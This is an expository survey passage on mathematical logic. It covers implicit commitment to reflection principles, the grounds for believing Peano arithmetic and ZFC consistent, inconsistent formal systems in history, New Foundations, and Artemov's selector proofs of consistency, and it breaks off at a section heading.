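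Brauer also concludes that nobody can be mathematically certain that a particular formal system, given by a list of axioms and schemas, contains exactly the statements that are mathematically certain. Anyone who was certain of this could also be certain that the system was consistent, which the system does not prove. This resembles Benacerraf's conclusion about machines.

Brauer doubts that his argument extends to theories we are merely justified in believing. A similar argument for justification would imply that nobody is ever justified in believing an inconsistent theory. That seems too strict, since Frege had good reasons for his axioms, which turned out to be inconsistent.

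Horsten's idea of entitlement covers such theories. Working in a theory presupposes that it is consistent. Anyone who does so may believe this by default, provided that she has no sufficient reason to doubt it and that any attempt to justify it would rest on assumptions no more secure. On this view, Frege was presumably entitled to believe that his system was consistent until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 about the contradiction. A person can therefore be entitled to a false belief, which is why Brauer regards entitlement as weaker than justification.

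Halbach replies that soundness proofs are not trivial and that logicians have made bad mistakes even in stating the rules of logic. He would not accept Horsten's move in place of a soundness proof in a logic exam. That is fair, but Horsten claims only that one may believe the conclusion without a proof. The mistakes are a bigger problem for Horsten, because they suggest that people often presuppose that unsound rules are sound.

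The philosopher Cezary Cieśliński proposed a formal theory of what is believable in order to explain a similar step from a theory to statements it cannot prove. His *Minimalism and the generalisation problem* (2018) is about theories of truth whose only axioms for truth have the form "'S' is true if and only if S". Such a theory proves for each sentence that either it or its negation is true, but does not prove the generalisation that this holds for all sentences. If we accept the theory, Cieśliński's axioms for "believable" imply that such generalisations are believable. Głowacki and Łełyk prefer this approach to its main rivals, but argue that it does not support the view Cieśliński wanted to defend, that the notion of truth is "epistemically light".

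### Two axioms for commitment

Łełyk and Nicolai (2022), in *A Theory of Implicit Commitment*, propose axioms for commitment itself. They use a weak theory called EA, which has exponentiation but only very limited induction, to check facts about formulas and proofs. Their two axioms are roughly these:

- Invariance: suppose that a simple procedure turns every proof in T′ into a proof in T with the same conclusion, and that EA proves that it always works. Then accepting T commits one to everything that accepting T′ does.
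- Axiomatic reflection: suppose EA proves that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms of T. Then accepting T commits one to "for every n, φ(n)".

They also assume that people are committed to the logical consequences of their commitments. The two axioms together yield uniform reflection for any T that contains EA, although neither looks like a claim that T is sound. To see this, let φ(x) be any formula, and let C(p, n) be the sentence "if p codes a proof in T of φ(n), then φ(n)".

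1. T proves C(p, n) for any particular p and n. If p does code such a proof, then T proves φ(n), and so proves the conditional. If it doesn't, T can verify this by calculation, and the conditional holds because its "if" part is false.
2. EA can prove that this method works for every p and n.
3. Let T′ be EA with all the sentences C(p, n) as additional axioms. By line 2, a simple procedure turns proofs in T′ into proofs in T. By invariance, accepting T therefore brings all the commitments of accepting T′.
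4. EA proves that every C(p, n) is an axiom of T′, because we defined T′ that way. By axiomatic reflection, accepting T′ commits one to "for all p and n, C(p, n)".
5. So accepting T commits one to this statement too, and it is uniform reflection for φ.

The axioms yield nothing beyond uniform reflection and its consequences. Neither axiom alone commits someone who accepts PA to anything that PA does not prove. Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, show that the derivation still works if invariance covers only procedures that run in polynomial time, which makes the invariance axiom even harder to object to. They also extend the approach to repeated reflection and to theories that are not about numbers.

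Axiomatic reflection requires EA to prove that all the instances are axioms. If it were enough that they were axioms, and ZFC is consistent, anyone who accepted PA would be committed to the consistency of ZFC. For each number n that does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, PA proves that it does not. One could therefore describe a list that contains the axioms of PA and every true sentence of this form, and if ZFC is consistent, the list would contain such a sentence for every number. The stricter axiom doesn't have this consequence, because EA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent.

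Łełyk and Nicolai argue that both axioms preserve justification, so someone justified in believing T is also justified in believing uniform reflection for T. They consider axiomatic reflection safer than uniform reflection because it applies only to axioms, and one can always check whether a sentence is an axiom. Some consistent theories prove φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, but also prove that φ fails for some number. Uniform reflection makes such a theory inconsistent. Axiomatic reflection does so only if every instance of φ is an axiom of the theory, in which case the conflict would be easy to see.

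This defence works for axiomatic reflection alone, but invariance lets one change the list of axioms. In line 3, sentences that T merely proves became axioms of T′. If EA can show that a theory proves every instance of φ, one can make those instances axioms in the same way. Łełyk and Nicolai accept that in such a case the commitments become inconsistent. So anyone who hesitates to infer "for every n, φ(n)" from the fact that T proves every instance has a reason to hesitate over the two axioms together, even if each seems harmless.

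### Positions that stop at one theory

Dean's main objection to the thesis is that some people have a coherent reason to accept a theory and nothing beyond it. He calls a theory epistemically stable if there is a coherent rationale for accepting it that does not oblige anyone to accept statements the theory cannot prove. Accepting a stable theory for that reason does not commit one to reflection.

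One of his examples is finitism, as the philosopher William Tait describes it. A finitist reasons only about finite sequences and operations she can construct on them, and does not accept the general idea of a function or an infinite collection. Tait argues that she can prove exactly what primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) proves. But adding uniform reflection to PRA gives PA, whose induction axioms go well beyond finitism. If accepting PRA committed her to uniform reflection, she would have to give up finitism.

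Brauer answers that the finitist does not accept PRA as a whole. She accepts each of its axioms as she comes to it, but she would need the general idea of a function to describe them all, as Tait himself acknowledged. Brauer's thesis applies only to someone who accepts a theory under a description of its axioms that she can understand. Łełyk and Nicolai similarly reply that any justification for PRA as a formal system would also support statements that PRA cannot prove. This seems right. The finitist is limited to the theorems of a system that she cannot recognise as her own, like the machine that cannot find out its own program.

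Dean's other example is harder to answer. The philosopher Daniel Isaacson argued that PA contains exactly the arithmetical truths that one can perceive from a grasp of the structure of the whole numbers, either directly or by way of other such truths. To see that Con(PA) is true, one also needs the ideas of provability and consistency, which are not arithmetical even though numbers can code them. Colclough (2024), in *Components of arithmetic theory acceptance*, stresses that a follower of Isaacson may still believe Con(PA). But the follower's reasons would have to come from something other than accepting PA.

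Dean also notes that reflection principles are generally equivalent to strong forms of induction along infinite orderings. Over PA, for example, uniform reflection is equivalent to induction along ε₀. It is less obvious that someone who accepts PA must accept this induction principle than that she must trust PA, although the two are equivalent.

Brauer concedes that Isaacson's view refutes the most general form of the thesis. A very clever animal might understand the axioms of PA and reason with them without any concept of proof, and it would not be committed to reflection. He therefore restricts the thesis to creatures that have the concept of proof, which thousands of mathematics students acquire every year. The restriction is reasonable, but it concedes part of Isaacson's claim, because the commitment now depends on a concept that accepting PA does not require.

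Nicolai and Piazza instead argue for a weaker commitment. On their view, anyone who accepts a theory is committed to its "semantic core", which consists of the axioms for truth and the statement that all the theory's own axioms are true, without induction for statements about truth. By Leigh's theorem, adding this core to PA proves no new arithmetical theorems, so Isaacson's follower can accept it and still hold that PA is complete for arithmetic. Her other commitments depend on why she accepts PA. Someone who shares Feferman's view of induction will apply induction to statements about truth and arrive at much stronger theories.

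Colclough explains that this removes the conflict because the thesis now allows commitments that use new words such as "true", while stability concerns only statements in the theory's own language. But the semantic core of PA does not imply that PA is consistent, as Nicolai and Piazza acknowledge. So their thesis no longer explains why it seems incoherent to accept PA while doubting its consistency, which is what made the original thesis attractive.

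### The overthinking objection

In March 2026 Halbach raised a different difficulty, which he calls the overthinking objection. A person who accepts a reasonable theory might implicitly commit herself to every sentence, because the theory becomes inconsistent after enough reflection. Halbach looked for examples among theories that seem reasonable at the start, which excludes PA plus the negation of Con(PA), since nobody should accept that theory.

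One of Halbach's examples adds to PA a truth predicate that applies to all sentences, including those that contain the word "true". The predicate has the usual axioms for "not", "and" and "for every", and the induction axioms may contain it. The theory proves that everything derivable in pure logic is true, including every sentence of the form "A or not A". It proves no arithmetical sentence that PA doesn't, and Halbach finds it reasonable.

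Now add the statement that everything this theory proves is true, then the same statement for the enlarged theory, and so on. Every finite stage proves only true sentences of arithmetic, so nothing looks wrong. But Halbach points to a problem related to a result that the philosopher Vann McGee published in 1985. Let V be a sentence equivalent to "at least one sentence in the following series is not true: V, 'V is true', ''V is true' is true', and so on". One can then argue roughly as follows:

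1. Suppose that V does not hold. Then every sentence in the series is true.
2. All the sentences after V are therefore true. The first of them states that V is true, the next that the second sentence in the series is true, and so on. By the axiom for "for every", it is then true that every sentence in the series is true.
3. "Every sentence in the series is true" is equivalent to "not V". So "not V" is true, and V is not true. But V is in the series, so by line 1 it is true. This is a contradiction, so V holds.
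4. Since one stage proves V, the next stage proves that V is true, the stage after that proves that "V is true" is true, and so on.

The finite stages together prove, for each sentence in the series, that it is true. They also prove V, which implies that at least one sentence in the series is not true. This is not yet a contradiction, because V does not specify which sentence is untrue, and any proof can use only finitely many of the results about individual sentences. But uniform reflection combines all these results into the statement that every sentence in the series is true, which contradicts V.

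Halbach's other main example is a theory with infinitely many truth predicates, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. Each applies only to sentences whose truth predicates come later in the list, so none applies to sentences that contain it. All the theory's arithmetical theorems are true, yet it is inconsistent with uniform reflection for itself. One cannot blame this on a truth predicate that applies to sentences containing it, but one can blame the order of the predicates, since T₀ depends on T₁, T₁ on T₂, and so on without end. Halbach agrees that one should repeat reflection only along an ordering without such an endless descent.

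A defender of the thesis could answer that both theories were already unreasonable. Halbach replies that it is then unclear what makes a theory unreasonable, and that the thesis must be stated more precisely before anyone can settle the matter. His examples are not a problem for PA, because if its axioms are true of the whole numbers, reflection adds only further truths. But someone who accepts a less familiar theory can't use the thesis to conclude that reflection is safe without first ruling out that the theory is like one of Halbach's.

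Halbach suspects that implicit commitment to a theory's soundness is "a delusion". When people accept a theory, they quickly assume that some structure satisfies it or add a theory of truth for it. They then put together an informal soundness proof, forget the additional assumptions it used, and conclude that they were committed to soundness from the start. They lose this confidence with more precarious theories, where it isn't clear what they would need to assume for such a proof.

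His suspicion fits the way mathematicians talk about PA. If asked why they believe PA is consistent, most would probably say that its axioms are true of the whole numbers, which is the first step of the argument from truth. The rest of the argument requires induction about truth, which few of them would object to. A mathematician who accepts PA in this way has good grounds for thinking it sound, but those grounds come from her understanding of the numbers and of truth. Someone who had learnt the axioms as a list and merely used them would not have these grounds.

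## Why mathematicians believe arithmetic and set theory are consistent

Someone who understands the whole numbers can argue that PA is consistent because its axioms are true of those numbers and truths do not contradict one another. Not everyone finds this convincing. In a 2010 lecture, Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields Medalist, said he seriously suspected that an inconsistency in PA might turn up. About a year later, Edward Nelson of Princeton announced that he had found one. Chow (2018) replies to both in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*. He points out that every consistency proof assumes something, so one has to look at what each proof assumes and what else a person must give up to reject it.

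### The whole numbers as a definite structure

In ZFC one can prove that PA is consistent by constructing the set of whole numbers and checking that PA's axioms hold of it. Much weaker axioms are enough, and by ordinary mathematical standards this proof settles the question. It assumes that the numbers go on for ever, which anyone who asks whether PA is consistent already grants, because PA's definition covers formulas of every length. It also assumes that each formula, however often "for every" and "there is" alternate in it, expresses a property that a number definitely has or lacks.

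Voevodsky doubted this because some of these properties are uncomputable. If someone proved both P and "not P" in PA, we might have no way to find out which of them was false of the numbers, so perhaps P has no definite meaning. Few mathematicians share this doubt, and you don't have to believe in a realm of infinite sets to dismiss it. Chow mentions that Feferman rejected such a realm and still found the argument completely convincing.

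Some consistency proofs avoid the notion of truth. *Classical Logic without Bivalance* (2025) starts from explicit basic rules for arithmetic and shows that they support every axiom of PA but no contradiction. The proof still uses ordinary induction, and the paper does not present the proof as safer than PA.

### Gentzen's proof

Gerhard Gentzen's proof from the 1930s that arithmetic is consistent assumes much less about infinite structures. Chow explains it as a game. The board holds a few sentences, and you win when one of them is a true statement about particular numbers that you can check by calculation. If you pick "A or B" or "there is an x such that …", you add one of its cases to the board and keep the original. If you pick "A and B" or "for every x …", your opponent replaces it with a case of their choice.

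Suppose the board holds "every number has P, or some number lacks P", where P is a property you can check by calculation. You add both halves and then pick "every number has P". Your opponent has to replace it with a particular case, say "7 has P". If that is true, you win. If it is false, you go back to "some number lacks P" and add "7 lacks P", which is true, so you win in either case without knowing whether every number has P.

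Gentzen showed how to turn any proof in PA into a winning strategy for the sentence it proves. There is no winning strategy for "0 = 1", so PA does not prove it.

The strategies must also finish after finitely many moves. To show this, Gentzen tracked the play with ordinals below ε₀ and relied on the principle that no computable sequence of these ordinals decreases forever.

A descending sequence that starts at ω² must first step to an ordinal of the form ω·a + b, meaning a copies of ω followed by b more places, where a and b are whole numbers. If it steps to ω·3 + 5, it can take at most five steps before the 3 has to drop. The next ordinal might be ω·2 + 1,000,000, which allows a million steps before the 2 has to drop, but the 2 can never go back up to 3. After at most three such drops, only a whole number is left, which can only decrease until it reaches 0.

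In a descending sequence that starts at ω^ω, the first step down fixes a finite highest power of ω, and the same argument then applies to one power after another. For larger ordinals, the exponents can themselves contain powers of ω, as in ω^(ω² + 1), but each ordinal below ε₀ has only finitely many levels of exponents. The sequence always ends, although nobody can put a limit on its length in advance.

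PA can prove this for any fixed number of storeys but not for all of them at once. (Sergei Artemov's argument about consistency within PA uses a similar gap between each case and all cases.) The rest of Gentzen's proof can be carried out in the weak theory PRA. He therefore reduced the consistency of PA, which has induction for arbitrarily complicated properties, to PRA and one principle about computable descending sequences. PRA with this principle proves Con(PA) but lacks most of PA's induction axioms. It is therefore neither weaker nor stronger than PA, so the proof does not conflict with Gödel's theorem.

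Voevodsky objected that Gentzen could only call the principle self-evident, because Gödel's theorem shows that the usual induction techniques cannot prove it. Chow answers that Gentzen did argue for it, using a kind of induction that is not unusual in mathematics. The proof of the Graph Minor Theorem, a result about networks, uses far stronger induction, and nobody seems to have rejected the proof for that reason. If Voevodsky would accept only a proof in a weaker theory, he was rejecting all consistency proofs regardless of their merits.

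Chow grants that it is reasonable to ask whether the principle is as elementary as it looks. With each new storey, the induction in the argument must handle a more complicated property. Someone who doubts PA because it allows induction on complicated properties can doubt this argument for the same reason. Gentzen's proof will mainly reassure people who find descending sequences clearer than long strings of "for every" and "there is".

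### Constructive interpretations

Constructive arithmetic has the same axioms as PA but a logic without the general principle "A or not A". Gödel and Gentzen independently showed that PA is consistent if constructive arithmetic is. The proof replaces "A or B" with "not both not A and not B", and "some x has P" with "not every x lacks P". This turns every theorem of PA into a theorem of constructive arithmetic and leaves "0 = 1" unchanged, so a contradiction in PA would give one in constructive arithmetic too. Doubts about "A or not A" are therefore no reason to doubt that PA is consistent, but doubts about induction still are, because both theories use it.

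Gödel's later Dialectica interpretation replaces "for every x there is a y" with a rule for computing y from x. More complicated sentences need rules that take other rules as their input, and one has to accept that computations with such rules always finish.

*The Price of Mathematical Scepticism* (2021) considers a finitist, who does not accept the whole numbers as a completed totality and so cannot use the short argument from truth. Unless she accepts either Gentzen's induction or Gödel's higher-order rules, she has to doubt even that PA has no proof of a contradiction whose length is at most a googolplex (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros).

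Chow also describes a result by Harvey Friedman for people who distrust logicians' axioms but trust ordinary mathematics. It concerns the Bolzano–Weierstrass principle for fractions, which says that every bounded infinite sequence of fractions has an infinite subsequence whose terms get arbitrarily close together. If PA is inconsistent, then this principle is inconsistent with some very weak axioms. This is because the principle implies that uncomputable sets exist, such as the set of all programs that eventually stop, and applying it repeatedly yields PA's axioms. Anyone who thinks PA might be inconsistent should therefore have the same worry about a standard theorem from a first course in analysis.

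### Nelson's doubts

In his 1986 book *Predicative Arithmetic*, Nelson argued that induction was circular. He said that we explain the whole numbers as the things for which induction holds, but the properties in the induction axioms may themselves refer to all whole numbers, so the explanation already assumes that we know what the whole numbers are. According to *Formalism 25* (2025), he suspected that PA was inconsistent but did not claim to know it until he thought he had a proof.

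The proof Nelson announced in September 2011 was meant to show that even primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) is inconsistent, as the title of the posthumous *Inconsistency of Primitive Recursive Arithmetic* (2015) indicates. It used Gregory Chaitin's theorem that for any consistent theory there is a limit L such that the theory cannot prove, of any particular number, that only programs longer than L can print it. L must be greater than the length of the theory's shortest description. Nelson applied the theorem to a long series of restricted theories and kept L the same throughout. Terence Tao objected that the series contained more than 2^L theories, so some of them have no description shorter than L, and Chaitin's theorem does not apply to those with that limit.

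Daniel Tausk independently found an error. Nelson withdrew the claim at once and, according to the introduction to his *Elements* (2015), resumed work on the project the next day. One failed refutation is weak evidence that PA is consistent. Nelson's decades of work on the subject add some support, because he was a capable mathematician who wanted to find a contradiction and did not find one.

### Long use without contradiction

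Nobody has found a contradiction in Peano arithmetic (PA) in more than a century of use. The bbchallenge wiki's *Cryptids* lists a Turing machine with 372 states that stops if and only if PA is inconsistent, and one with 215 states that does the same for the set theory ZFC. Running such a machine for a long time without it stopping would not prove consistency, because it might still stop later.

A more limited goal than proving PA consistent is to prove, from very modest assumptions, that any contradiction in PA must be at least n symbols long, for some large n. PA itself can prove this for each n, in a proof whose length is at most a fixed power of n. But the logician Pavel Pudlák and others conjecture that in much weaker theories the proofs must grow faster than any power of n. If they are right, Chow notes, a proof from modest assumptions would rule out only contradictions much shorter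 than the proof itself.

The record of use looks more impressive when one considers what explains it. Suppose a program searches for positive whole numbers a and b with a² = 2b². Mathematicians are certain that it will never find any, because the square root of 2 is not a fraction. Chow imagines a strict formalist, for whom mathematical symbols have no meaning, who can observe that mathematicians' predictions about such searches keep coming true but cannot explain why. Everyone else can explain it by the truth of the theorems. The record therefore supports PA mostly by supporting the belief that its axioms are true, and that belief was already mathematicians' reason for thinking PA consistent.

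These grounds are less independent than they look, since each uses some form of induction. Still, a doubter has to reject all of them, along with a good deal of ordinary mathematics. Chow expects that if someone found a contradiction in PA, mathematicians would work out which axioms caused it and move to a theory that avoids the problem.

### The picture behind set theory

Set theorists usually picture sets as formed in stages. At each stage, any collection of sets from earlier stages becomes a set, and the stages continue through the infinite ordinals. V_α is the collection of all sets formed before stage α.

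This picture explains why ZFC avoids the contradiction that Russell derived in Frege's system from the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. A set formed in stages is never a member of itself, so Russell's set would have to contain every set, but there is no stage at which all sets are available to be collected. The picture also makes most of ZFC's axioms plausible. It gives less support to the axiom of replacement. Under this axiom, if each member of a given set is assigned a set, the assigned sets also form a set, which requires the stages to continue very far.

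One also has to accept that "any collection" of the members of an infinite set is a definite idea. *The Price of Mathematical Scepticism* distinguishes several degrees of this belief. If a person believes in arbitrary infinite sequences of whole numbers, she can conclude that the standard theory of numbers and sets of numbers is consistent. If she also believes in arbitrary functions on such sequences, she can conclude the same about the theory one level up. But then she must also accept as objectively true the Banach–Tarski theorem, which states that a solid ball can be divided into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls, each the same size as the original. ZFC is much higher still, so a person who accepts PA because she believes in the whole numbers would have to believe much more to accept ZFC.

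### Stronger axioms as evidence

Set theorists have also studied many axioms that go beyond ZFC. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite number κ so large that V_κ satisfies the axioms of ZFC, so ZFC plus the axiom that one exists proves that ZFC is consistent. Stronger large cardinal axioms similarly prove the consistency of theories with weaker ones. Logicians can construct artificial theories that do not fit into this ordering by strength, but theories that people proposed for unrelated reasons have nearly always fitted.

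The ordering of theories by strength is poor evidence of consistency on its own, because an inconsistent theory proves everything and would fit at the top. But the ordering makes attempts at refutation more informative. A contradiction in ZFC would also be a contradiction in every stronger theory, so anyone who looks for one in a stronger theory is also testing ZFC. The logician Jack Silver hoped to refute measurable cardinals, which are far larger than the first inaccessible cardinal, but instead developed a detailed and apparently coherent theory of what the universe of sets is like if they exist.

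Strong axioms also have consequences for much simpler questions, and mathematicians can sometimes check these. If a theory proves that a certain program never stops and the program stops, the theory is inconsistent. Other consequences can be proved without the strong axioms. Around 1990 Richard Laver studied an operation for which a(bc) always equals (ab)(ac). He showed that a program can decide which expressions must be equal under this law, but his proof assumed one of the strongest large cardinal axioms known. Patrick Dehornoy later proved the same result without any such axiom. This is modest evidence for the axiom, which could have implied something false. But an inconsistent axiom could also have led to Laver's result, since every statement, true or false, follows from a contradiction.

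### Cardinals near the edge of inconsistency

The strongest axioms concern elementary embeddings. An elementary embedding maps each set x to a set j(x) of which exactly the same statements are true. In the late 1960s William Reinhardt proposed that there is such a map from the universe of sets to itself, other than the one that leaves every set unchanged. Kenneth Kunen soon proved that this contradicts the axiom of choice. Assuming choice, there is no nontrivial elementary embedding even from V_(λ+2) to itself, for any ordinal λ. *Reinhardt Cardinals and Eventually Dominating Functions* (Mohammd 2025) gives a new proof of Kunen's theorem.

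Kunen's argument needs choice, and nobody had found a proof without it when Schlutzenberg (2024) wrote *On the consistency of ZF with an elementary embedding*. Schlutzenberg showed that, without choice, there can be an embedding of V_(λ+2) into itself if ZFC is consistent with I₀, one of the strongest axioms not known to contradict choice. *Inconsistency of Reinhardt cardinals with ZF* (McCallum, 2026) presents a proof that such embeddings are impossible one stage higher, at V_(λ+3), even without choice. If the proof is correct, Reinhardt's axiom is inconsistent with or without choice. McCallum also explains why the argument does not work at V_(λ+2). This matters because an argument that worked there would also refute I₀, which set theorists take seriously.

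Other recent work concerns axioms that are compatible with choice. *Large cardinals, structural reflection, and the HOD Conjecture* (2024) introduced exacting cardinals and the stronger ultraexacting cardinals. *The effects of forcing on exacting and ultraexacting cardinals* (2026) describes the idea behind them as a natural weakening of a property that Kunen's theorem rules out. If exacting cardinals exist, some sets cannot be defined even with the help of ordinals. The set theorist Hugh Woodin had conjectured that if another kind of large cardinal, called extendible, exists, then the universe is close to the sets that can be defined this way. Exacting and extendible cardinals each seem to be consistent with ZFC, but together they can refute Woodin's conjecture, so either the conjecture is false or the two axioms are inconsistent together.

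*Large cardinals beyond HOD* (2025) notes that ultraexacting cardinals, unlike all earlier large cardinals, become much stronger when other large cardinals are present. This calls into question whether strong axioms can be arranged in a single order of strength. That order is now weaker evidence that the strongest axioms are consistent, but ZFC is so much weaker than these axioms that the evidence for its consistency hardly changes.

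### Systems that failed

Good logicians have proposed inconsistent systems several times.

| System | Proposed | Contradiction found | What caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frege's *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* | 1893 | 1902, by Bertrand Russell | the set of sets that are not members of themselves |
| Alonzo Church's first logic | 1932 | 1935, by Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser | a paradox about listing all definable functions |
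| Quine's *Mathematical Logic*, first edition | 1940 | 1942, by Rosser | the ordinal of all ordinals |
| Per Martin-Löf's type theory | 1971 | 1972, by Jean-Yves Girard | a type that contains all types |
| Reinhardt cardinals with choice | late 1960s | about 1970, by Kunen | the combinatorics of infinite sets |

Five failures among the serious proposals of about eighty years is a lot, and it suggests that an expert's confidence in a new system is weak evidence that the system is consistent. Martin-Löf even had an argument that would have implied his system was consistent, but it relied on assumptions as strong as the system's own, so it offered no protection against inconsistency. The list doesn't yield an error rate, because nobody has counted the comparable systems that survived, and some of those may be inconsistent too.

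All five contradictions were found within about ten years. PA and ZFC have lasted roughly a century and had many more users, so a mistake of the usual kind would very probably have been found by now. The first four contradictions also all came from a collection or function that ranges over a totality to which it belongs. ZFC's stages exclude such collections, and PA has no collections at all. The record is less reassuring about a contradiction with an enormously long proof, because no one would have discovered it.

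### New Foundations

NF, the set theory Quine published in 1937 in "New Foundations for Mathematical Logic", has a set of all sets, which seems likely to lead to paradox. Quine avoided the known contradictions by restricting which formulas can define sets. A formula may define a set only if its variables can be numbered so that, wherever "x is a member of y" occurs, y's number is one higher than x's. "x is not a member of x" fails this test, so Russell's set does not arise. NF has no picture like that of the stages to explain why the rule should work, and in 1953 Ernst Specker proved that NF contradicts the axiom of choice.

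The consistency of NF remained open for more than eighty years. Holmes gave a long and intricate proof in *Quine's "New Foundations" is consistent* (2015), and in 2024 Holmes and Sky Wilshaw completed a version that the proof checker Lean verified (*On the consistency of NF via Fuzzy Forcing*, 2025). A second proof followed in November 2026. According to a post by theHigherGeometer (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came up with the idea and Anthropic's Claude turned it into a Lean proof. The second proof shows that NF has the same strength as a variant that allows objects other than sets and has an axiom of infinity. That variant is consistent if a simple theory of types is. NF is therefore much weaker than ZFC, and anyone who accepts ZFC should accept that NF is consistent.

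Proof checkers also have flaws. In July 2026 the release notes for Lean (2026) described a bug that allowed a specially constructed program to prove any statement. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* recounts that Ramana Kumar had used it, with help from AI, to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. The developers published a fix an hour after receiving the bug report. A separately written checker did not have this bug, but it accepted a bogus proof based on another bug in Lean. These bugs were in the programs, not the underlying logic, and exploiting them took contrived proofs. There are also now two quite different proofs that NF is consistent.

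How natural a system feels is an unreliable guide to its consistency until people have tested it or proved something about it. Frege's logic seemed evident but was inconsistent. Quine's set theory New Foundations (NF) is consistent, even though it seemed arbitrary.

### Kreisel's question about other kinds of evidence

In 1972 Georg Kreisel asked whether non-mathematical evidence could establish that a formal system is sound. Gödel's theorem does not settle the question. Kreisel considered two kinds of evidence: experience with formal systems, and an abstract philosophical interpretation of what a system is about (Buechner 2020, *Using Kreisel's Way Out to Refute Lucas-Penrose-Putnam Anti-Functionalist Arguments*).

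Kreisel called the appeal to experience a sham. Nobody has worked out the statistical principles for judging such evidence, and those principles would have to distinguish evidence for a whole system from evidence for a part of it. This is a difficulty for ZFC because most mathematics needs only a small part of its strength, so a century of successful use mainly supports much weaker theories. Kreisel also objected that people come to trust a system by thinking about what its terms mean, not by collecting cases.

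He may have been too dismissive of experience, which did expose the five failures. It is reasonable to trust a system more after many able people have tried and failed to derive a contradiction from it. But he was right about what convinces people, since mathematicians trusted arithmetic long before anyone had a record of how formal systems had fared.

A machine could have the first kind of evidence. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. It learns to assign a high probability to the statement that PA has no contradiction up to any given length, long before it could have checked all the proofs of that length. It can learn to do the same for ZFC if ZFC is consistent, and it promptly learns to assign a low probability to the consistency of inconsistent theories. This does not conflict with Gödel's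 theorem, because assigning a high probability to a statement does not prove it.

The second kind is harder to judge. Buechner points out that if no program could reflect on the meaning of mathematical terms as people do, people and machines would differ even if neither could prove a system's Gödel sentence. But Gödel's theorems do not show that this reflection is uncomputable, so that would need a separate argument. Penrose has more recently written that mathematicians have to trust the rules they use. Buechner replies that this weakens Penrose's case against machines, unless Penrose can show that a machine is unable to trust anything.

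## Trusting each proof and trusting all proofs

A mathematician who trusts the rules of PA need not have any opinion about PA as a whole. She can check each proof line by line and accept its conclusion. PA can justify each of these conclusions, but not the general claim that whatever it proves is true. In *The Provability of Consistency* (2019), Sergei Artemov argued that this case-by-case justification is enough for PA to prove its own consistency.

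### Checking a particular proof

Let t be a particular number and F a sentence of arithmetic. As in the derivation from Łełyk and Nicolai's axioms, either t codes a proof of F, so PA proves F, or PA can verify by calculation that t does not code a proof of F. In both cases PA proves "if t codes a proof of F, then F". Logicians call this explicit reflection. According to Artemov's *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025), Gödel noticed it in 1938, but his work was not published until 1995.

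The argument works only if we can inspect t. The statement "if some number codes a proof of F, then F" gives us no specific number to inspect. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this statement only if it already proves F.

Suppose a mathematician finds a note in which a dead colleague claims to have proved a theorem in PA, but the proof is lost. If she had the proof, she could check it and accept the theorem without any view about whether PA is sound. Without it, even if she is certain that her colleague made no mistake, she must also believe that what PA proves is true to accept the theorem.

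### PA's proofs about its own parts

PA has infinitely many axioms, but any one proof uses only finitely many of them. In 1952 Andrzej Mostowski showed that, for any finite set of PA's axioms, PA proves that set consistent. So if PA contained a contradiction, it would follow from a finite set of axioms that PA proves consistent.

The proofs use the familiar argument that the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth. PA cannot define truth for all its sentences, but it can give partial truth definitions, which cover sentences up to any fixed level of complexity, measured by how often "for every" and "there is" alternate. Roughly, a sentence of the form "there is an x such that …" is true at one level if, for some number x, the rest is true by the definition for the level below. Each definition therefore contains the previous one and is longer. No single formula of PA covers all the levels.

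One fixed level is enough for a part with finitely many axioms, because logicians can first rewrite its proofs in a standard form with no formulas more complicated than the axioms. PA then proves that the axioms are true by the definition for that level, that the rules preserve this kind of truth, and that 0 = 1 is not true.

These results do not give a proof of Con(PA) in PA, because each part needs a different proof, and the proofs use induction for more and more complicated properties. PA can prove "for every n, PA proves that the part with the first n axioms is consistent". But going from this to the conclusion that all these parts are consistent requires uniform reflection, the principle that what PA proves is true.

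### Artemov's selector proof

Artemov (2024) thinks that a consistency proof does not need this last inference. In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, he reads Hilbert as treating consistency as an infinite series of statements: "0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", and so on. He claims only that Hilbert's methods fit this view, not that Hilbert put it this way himself.

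A selector proof of such a series has two parts. The selector is a computable procedure that, given n, produces a PA proof of the nth statement. The verifier is a single PA proof that the selector always succeeds.

Textbooks already contain proofs of this kind. One example is the proof of complete induction, the principle that if each number has a property whenever all smaller numbers have it, then every number has it. PA cannot state this for all properties in one sentence, so the usual proof is a recipe that applies ordinary induction to "every number smaller than x has the property". We can see that the recipe works for any property. Artemov argues that if we count this as a proof in PA, we should count selector proofs of consistency too.

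Artemov's simplest example concerns T(ω), the theory that contains PA and the consistency statements for the finite stages T(0), T(1), T(2) and so on. Any proof in T(ω) uses only axioms of some T(n). The consistency of T(n) is an axiom of T(ω), so the proof does not end in 0 = 1. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi asked Artemov in 2021 what was wrong with this argument. Artemov answered that the argument is correct and is a selector proof that T(ω) is consistent. The argument does not prove the single sentence Con(T(ω)), so it does not conflict with Gödel's theorem.

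For PA itself, the selector takes a number d and constructs a PA proof along these lines:

1. If d codes a proof in PA, choose a level of complexity high enough for every formula in that proof.
2. Each axiom in the proof is true by the truth definition for that level, and the rules preserve this truth, so every line is true.
3. By the same definition, 0 = 1 is not true.
4. Therefore d does not code a proof of 0 = 1.

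PA can prove that this procedure works for every d. Selector proofs add no new theorems to PA. For example, if PA proves that the selector's output for 7 is a proof of the statement about 7, then explicit reflection gives that statement, which PA could also have proved in the ordinary way.

Harald Grobner's *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* extends the method to ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) and to every formal theory in the same language that contains ZF. These theories also prove the consistency of each of their finite parts. The selector lists the axioms used in a given derivation, finds the proof that those axioms are consistent, and derives from it that the derivation does not end in 0 = 1.

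### Whether Con(PA) goes beyond consistency

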